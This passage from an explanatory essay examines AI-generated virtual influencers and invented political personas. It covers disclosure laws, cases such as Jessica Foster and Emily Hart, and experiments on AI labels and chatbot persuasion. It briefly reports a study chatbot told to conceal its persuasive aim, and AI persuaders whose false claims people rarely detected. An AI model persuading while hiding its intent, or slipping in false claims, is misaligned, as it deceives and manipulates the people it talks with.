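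The agency repeated the survey in April 2024 with 1,000 participants and found that 53% followed a virtual influencer (Net Influencer, 2024). The two surveys were similar, so their similar results don't make either more accurate. The agency reports in *The State of Virtual Influencers in 2024* that 49% of the followers gave curiosity about the technology and creativity as a reason, which hardly suggests that they follow these accounts for trusted advice.

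In the 2022 survey, 45% of people aged 35 to 44 said they had bought something that a virtual influencer promoted. Lil Miquela and others have promoted brands as common as Samsung, so someone could truthfully say yes after buying a Samsung phone for other reasons. The agency also has a commercial interest in the market. By contrast, an April 2025 study by the World Federation of Advertisers, cited by Digiday, found that 96% of brands with no plans to use virtual influencers gave consumer trust as a reason. The figure excludes brands that do plan to use them.

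### What advertisers have to disclose

If labels reduce clicks as much as the Google test suggests, advertisers have little reason to add them voluntarily. Several laws now require disclosure, but only some cover an invented friend.

New York passed the most direct law in December 2025, effective June 2026. It requires anyone who makes a commercial advertisement to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation, made with generative AI or other software, that is meant to look like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

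This definition appears to cover an invented companion as well as the persona, because it does not depend on who has the leading role. It also appears to cover older computer graphics. But the law does not require the advertiser to say which figures are synthetic. Viewers who see a synthetic performer label on a picture of Lil Miquela with a friend may assume that it refers only to Lil Miquela. The friend could then still do much to make her social life seem real. The law also covers only advertisements, so an operator could build up that social life in unsponsored posts.

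Federal rules focus on what an endorsement claims. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, revised its endorsement guides to cover endorsers who only appear to be individuals, such as virtual influencers. Advertisers must disclose payment and must not falsely imply that an endorser has used a product. A 2024 FTC rule also bans testimonials that falsely suggest the person giving them exists.

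A synthetic friend who says "I loved the soup" could break that rule if viewers would take the friend for a real customer, but a friend who only smiles at the table probably gives no testimonial. The guides have long treated an obviously fictional scene, such as two unnamed shoppers discussing detergent, as no endorsement. The FTC can still act against any advertisement that misleads people about something that matters to their decision, but it would have to show that the friend's existence mattered to that decision.

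Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but not this article, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 50 places different duties on the companies that provide image generators and on those who use them.

Providers must mark generated images in a form that software can detect. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty also covers generated companions, but viewers do not see the mark.

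The EU AI Act requires users of AI to tell the audience when they publish a deepfake. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that this duty has no grace period, though it is unclear how it applies to individual creators who use somebody else's tool. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, but that is unlikely to protect an account that earns money. Images made before 2 August 2026 need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

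It is less clear whether a picture with an invented companion counts as a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears authentic. A fake picture of Rosalía having dinner with a persona plainly qualifies if it looks genuine. An invented friend resembles no existing person, so on a narrow reading the picture needs no visible label. A regulator could reply that the restaurant exists, or that the picture passes for a record of a real dinner. These duties apply only to AI systems, so they would not cover a persona and companion made entirely with traditional computer graphics.

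The European deepfake duty applies to a party's campaign video as well as to advertising. Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A campaign that generates a crowd of invented supporters around a real candidate would find it harder to argue that the picture resembles no real person.

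## Evidence from political persuasion

The political personas that drew the most press attention in 2025 and 2026 were invented supporters of real politicians. Their operators often pictured them with heads of state or groups of invented friends. Several won large audiences, but people can follow a persona without believing it exists, and those who do believe it may not change their political opinions. Believing that the person in the picture exists is also different from believing the claim in the caption.

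### Three cases

Jessica Foster appeared on Instagram at Thanksgiving 2025 as a blonde American soldier. Four months later the account had more than a million followers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting. More than 50 pictures and videos showed Foster on a tarmac with Donald Trump, in meetings with Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and the footballer Lionel Messi, and in pillow fights with fellow soldiers.

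The account had no AI label. Reporters exposed it by asking the Army, which found no record of such a soldier, and by looking at the uniforms, whose insignia sometimes suggested a staff sergeant and sometimes a one-star general. PolitiFact also identified the profile as AI-generated. Nobody has established who runs it. The account led followers to a page where they could pay for more revealing pictures, so money is at least as likely a motive as politics. Thousands of people admired Foster's looks in the comments, and some said the character was AI, but no one has measured whether the account changed anyone's views.

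More is known about who ran Emily Hart, an AI persona presented as a Trump-supporting nurse who loved rifles and Bible verses. A 22-year-old medical student in northern India, identified only as Sam, described the scheme to WIRED in a story published on 21 April 2026. Here too, the known effects are views and income. The account passed 10,000 followers within weeks and its videos got millions of views, according to IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI*. Sam designed the character to attract older American conservatives and earned a few thousand dollars a month, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026).

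The third case, a large set of TikTok accounts, comes closest to the companion pictures that Cascio Rizzo and colleagues studied. In three separate videos, a blonde stands with a group of women at a racetrack, a brunette with a group at a stadium, and a redhead with a group at a basketball court. Each says, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (The New York Times, 2026) reports at least 304 accounts, found from January 2026 onward, that shared AI-generated posts of this kind, none of them identified as AI. Many were recognizable by their shared captions, faces and sound effects.

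Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had over 500,000 views. Trump reposted at least one of the avatars. Researchers who read the comments thought many users believed the avatars were real people. The avatars' makers are unknown. TikTok reviewed the accounts, found no sign of a covert influence operation, and concluded that spammers were trying to attract engagement. It said it was removing the accounts.

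Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, told The New York Times that so many videos seemed designed to give a false sense of majority opinion. If so, the friends at the racetrack serve a different purpose from Isla Robin's companion in the bar. They don't need to make the blonde seem human or honest, because a viewer could find her ridiculous and still come away thinking that Trump has a lot of young supporters. But a viewer who realised that the friends were synthetic too would have no reason to count them as supporters.

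### What a million followers can show

Follower counts are a poor measure of persuasion because some followers may not be people. Bots may have inflated the engagement with the TikTok accounts, and nobody has published an audit of Foster's followers. Foster's posts received somewhat more than 100,000 comments. Even if each comment came from a different person who believed Foster was real, those people would amount to only about a tenth of the follower count, and what the rest believed is unknown.

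Many followers probably agreed with the persona before they found it. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes the pro-Trump avatars as part of efforts to energise Trump's existing movement. Suppose an account has a million followers, of whom 200,000 are bots, and 90% of the other 800,000 already support the candidate. The account could then win over at most 80,000 followers.

A persona might still help a campaign by making followers who already agree more likely to vote or donate, even without changing their opinions. Follower counts can also understate reach. Emily Hart had about 10,000 followers in those first weeks but millions of views, so most people who saw the character probably never followed it.

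Research on real candidates provides better evidence that popular videos don't necessarily persuade. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) analysed 16,572 short Instagram videos from 200 accounts of candidates for state legislatures. The candidates widely used the informal visual style that predicts engagement. Sui then ran two preregistered experiments with AI-generated videos, keeping the candidate's face, voice and message the same but varying the visual style and how personally the candidate addressed the viewer. Neither change made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

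A style that gets more likes can therefore make people respect a politician less. The result may not apply to Jessica Foster, because viewers judge a candidate as someone who might govern them, and nobody was asked to vote for Foster. But the experiments show that a researcher who measured only likes would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Election results cannot replace measurements of voters' attitudes. After Republicans suffered heavy losses in the November 2026 midterms, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the party's strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in political advertisements and had much left to try. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas, but nobody can tell from the result alone whether he would have won by more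 without them. Those deepfakes also showed a real politician, so they provide little evidence about invented supporters.

### Realistic pictures and false claims

It is easier to study whether a realistic picture makes people believe a claim. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 40 headlines with pictures. Half were true headlines with real photographs, and half were false headlines that the researchers had written to go with AI-generated images. Participants rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, and how much evidence it gave for the headline. They then saw the pairs again and rated how much they believed each headline, from 0 to 10.

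For the false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 more points of belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29. An image that seemed three points more realistic than an otherwise similar one would go with about one more point of belief. Belief did not depend on how surprising the picture was. Average belief was 4.14, so many participants were doubtful even after seeing a picture.

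These figures are correlations between ratings by the same people, so they have the same weakness as the link between human-likeness and trust in the first Isla Robin experiment. Guo and colleagues chose pictures that varied in realism, but they used each participant's own realism rating in the analysis, and someone who finds a story plausible may rate its picture as more realistic. They also chose headlines about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange events to avoid political opinions that participants already held, so the slopes may be different for a claim about immigration.

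The distinction between realism and evidence is still useful when considering companions. A generated picture of Foster with Trump looks like strong evidence that the two have met, whereas a picture of Foster alone in uniform is no evidence of that. But neither picture is evidence that a war is going well or that a tax should fall. Companions can directly support claims about the persona's life, but they can support a political claim only if the viewer also treats the persona as a credible witness.

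Telling people that a claim is false may undo much of the damage, at least for simple facts. When Guo and colleagues told participants which headlines were false, average belief in those headlines fell to 2.13 and no longer depended noticeably on how realistic the pictures had seemed. A separate group of 150 people who had not examined the pictures believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41) than the first group had before the correction, which suggests that looking closely at the pictures helps a little.

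### The same argument from a human or an AI

If seeming human makes a political message more persuasive, telling readers that an AI wrote it should make it less so. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each read a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

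Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the AI label could have reduced the effect modestly, but not by as much as a third. Support rose about as much with the AI label as with no label. Nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label, so disbelief cannot explain the lack of a significant difference.

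The researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm views, which made persuasion easier. Among participants who believed what they had read about the author, the gap between AI and human widened to 1.82 points and came close to significance (p = .063). Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

A study of conversations found much the same thing. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with the same AI, presented as either an AI tool or a human expert. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how far beliefs changed.

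Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its aim.

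People learned nothing new from the plain label, since 98 to 99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. This is the biggest obstacle to applying the result to synthetic personas, because many people who saw the avatars at the racetrack apparently did not know they were synthetic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their findings do not settle whether labels are useful in social media feeds. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is a better guide on this point, because 39% of its unlabelled group thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had.

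### Number of claims and human-likeness

What an AI says seems to matter more than how human it appears. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore instructed their chatbot to do this.

A later series of experiments set human-likeness against information, although the researchers had another purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters in typed conversations about British policies. The researchers then restricted the AI to human writing speed and message length, about 55 words per message instead of nearly 300.

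The slower AI seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but it changed attitudes by 4.2 points less. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

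The slower AI seemed more human but also made fewer claims, so the experiment can't rule out that seeming human helped a little and was outweighed by the loss of claims. It does suggest that making a source seem more human is a poor substitute for giving it more to say. Participants were also bad at recognizing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of .05).

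An Instagram persona has little room for this kind of persuasion. "America First" contains no checkable claim, and a caption of a few words can't fit 37 of them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas a person scrolling may look at a picture for a second or two. The chatbot findings make it harder to believe that a persona's companions would add much to an argument, but we can't infer from them what a picture does when there is hardly any argument.

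The effects of conversation also faded, with the AI's effect dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months. A changed attitude need not lead to action, either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, though *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on behaviour, including donations.

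### Trust without persuasion, and the reverse

Two further studies measured trust. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to read about a political organisation that planned to contact people through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. Participants trusted the organisation less, and found the contact less acceptable, when it planned to use the chatbot. None of them talked to the chatbot, so the study did not measure persuasion.

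Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of 3,208 Americans a short warning before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. The warning was that developers or users can prompt such systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively. It reduced attitude change by about 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale, without significantly lowering trust in generative AI.

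| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Trust and related ratings | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Named an AI as the author | Message seemed about as accurate | About the same |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Labelled the chatbot as AI | Warmth about the same | About the same |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also revealed its aim and instructions | Warmth 5 points lower | Cut by half |
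| Orchinik and Rand | Warned that chatbots may be out to persuade | Trust in AI in general about the same | Cut by about half |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Described an AI campaigner instead of a human | Trust in the organisation lower | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Made the AI slower and briefer | Human-likeness 7.5 points higher | 4.2 points lower |

No experiment in the table shows that AI labels lower trust but leave persuasion intact in the same people. The drop in trust comes from a study of organisations, and the unchanged persuasion comes from studies of messages and chatbots. In the one experiment that measured warmth and attitudes together, a plain AI label changed neither.

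If the combination does hold, it counts against the four-link chain as an account of politics, because the chain needs trust to lead to action. If persuasion survives a loss of trust, adding a companion may make a persona more trusted without making the persona's arguments more persuasive, and a study that measures only trust will overstate what the persona can do. This would apply most to messages full of facts, which a reader can weigh without trusting the author.

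Trust in a person's motives may differ from general trust. In both interventions that halved persuasion, people were told that the other side might be trying to persuade them. Identifying the source as a machine had no comparable effect. An avatar that appears to be a soldier or a nurse with a few friends hides the intent to persuade, because an ordinary citizen seems to have no campaign to run. With an "AI-generated" label, viewers would know that the citizen is invented but would still have to guess what the operator wants from them.

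Personal testimony also depends more on its source than an argument does. Readers can judge an argument for paying college athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a nurse's account of conditions on her ward, or a soldier's praise for a commander, is worth nothing if that person does not exist. Similarly, in Ozdemir's advertising experiments, virtual endorsers lost their disadvantage when they used rational instead of emotional language. Gallegos and colleagues expect AI labels to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more than the evidence-based messages they tested. If they are right, seeming real would matter most for the personal appeals that Foster and Hart were invented to deliver, which the experiments above did not test.

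### The untested effect of companions

No study seems to have varied who appears beside a political persona and then measured viewers' attitudes. Sui's method would suit such a study because it keeps the face, voice and message fixed while something else in the video changes. Viewers could see the same invented supporter alone, with a few friends, in a crowd or with a well-known politician. Only some viewers would see a label saying that the people are AI-generated.

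Participants would have to state their views before and after seeing the posts. They should include opponents and undecided people as well as supporters, whose views can't become much more favorable. Another group should read the message as plain text with no persona, to separate the persona's effect from the argument's. Some messages should make a reasoned argument and others should give personal testimony, to test whether companions help only when the evidence is the speaker's word.

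The researchers would also need to ask participants to estimate how many people in the country hold the persona's view. If a crowd of companions raised that estimate but did not change trust, the companions would be working by suggesting a majority, as Yoon suspects. Questions about whether the persona exists should come last. Asking about attitudes again a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

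Sample size is the main difficulty. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, a written argument moved opinion by nearly 10 points. If a companion increased that effect by a tenth, the difference would be about one point. Judging by the precision of the experiment's estimates, a researcher would need about 3,700 people for each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing four kinds of picture, each with and without a label, would take almost 30,000 people, and adding a second kind of message would double that.

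Even then, participants would see only a post or two, while Foster's followers could see more than 50 over four months. Small effects might accumulate with repetition, or followers might grow bored or suspicious. In a longer experiment, researchers could spend several weeks showing volunteers a feed that includes one persona's posts, then tell them which people were invented.
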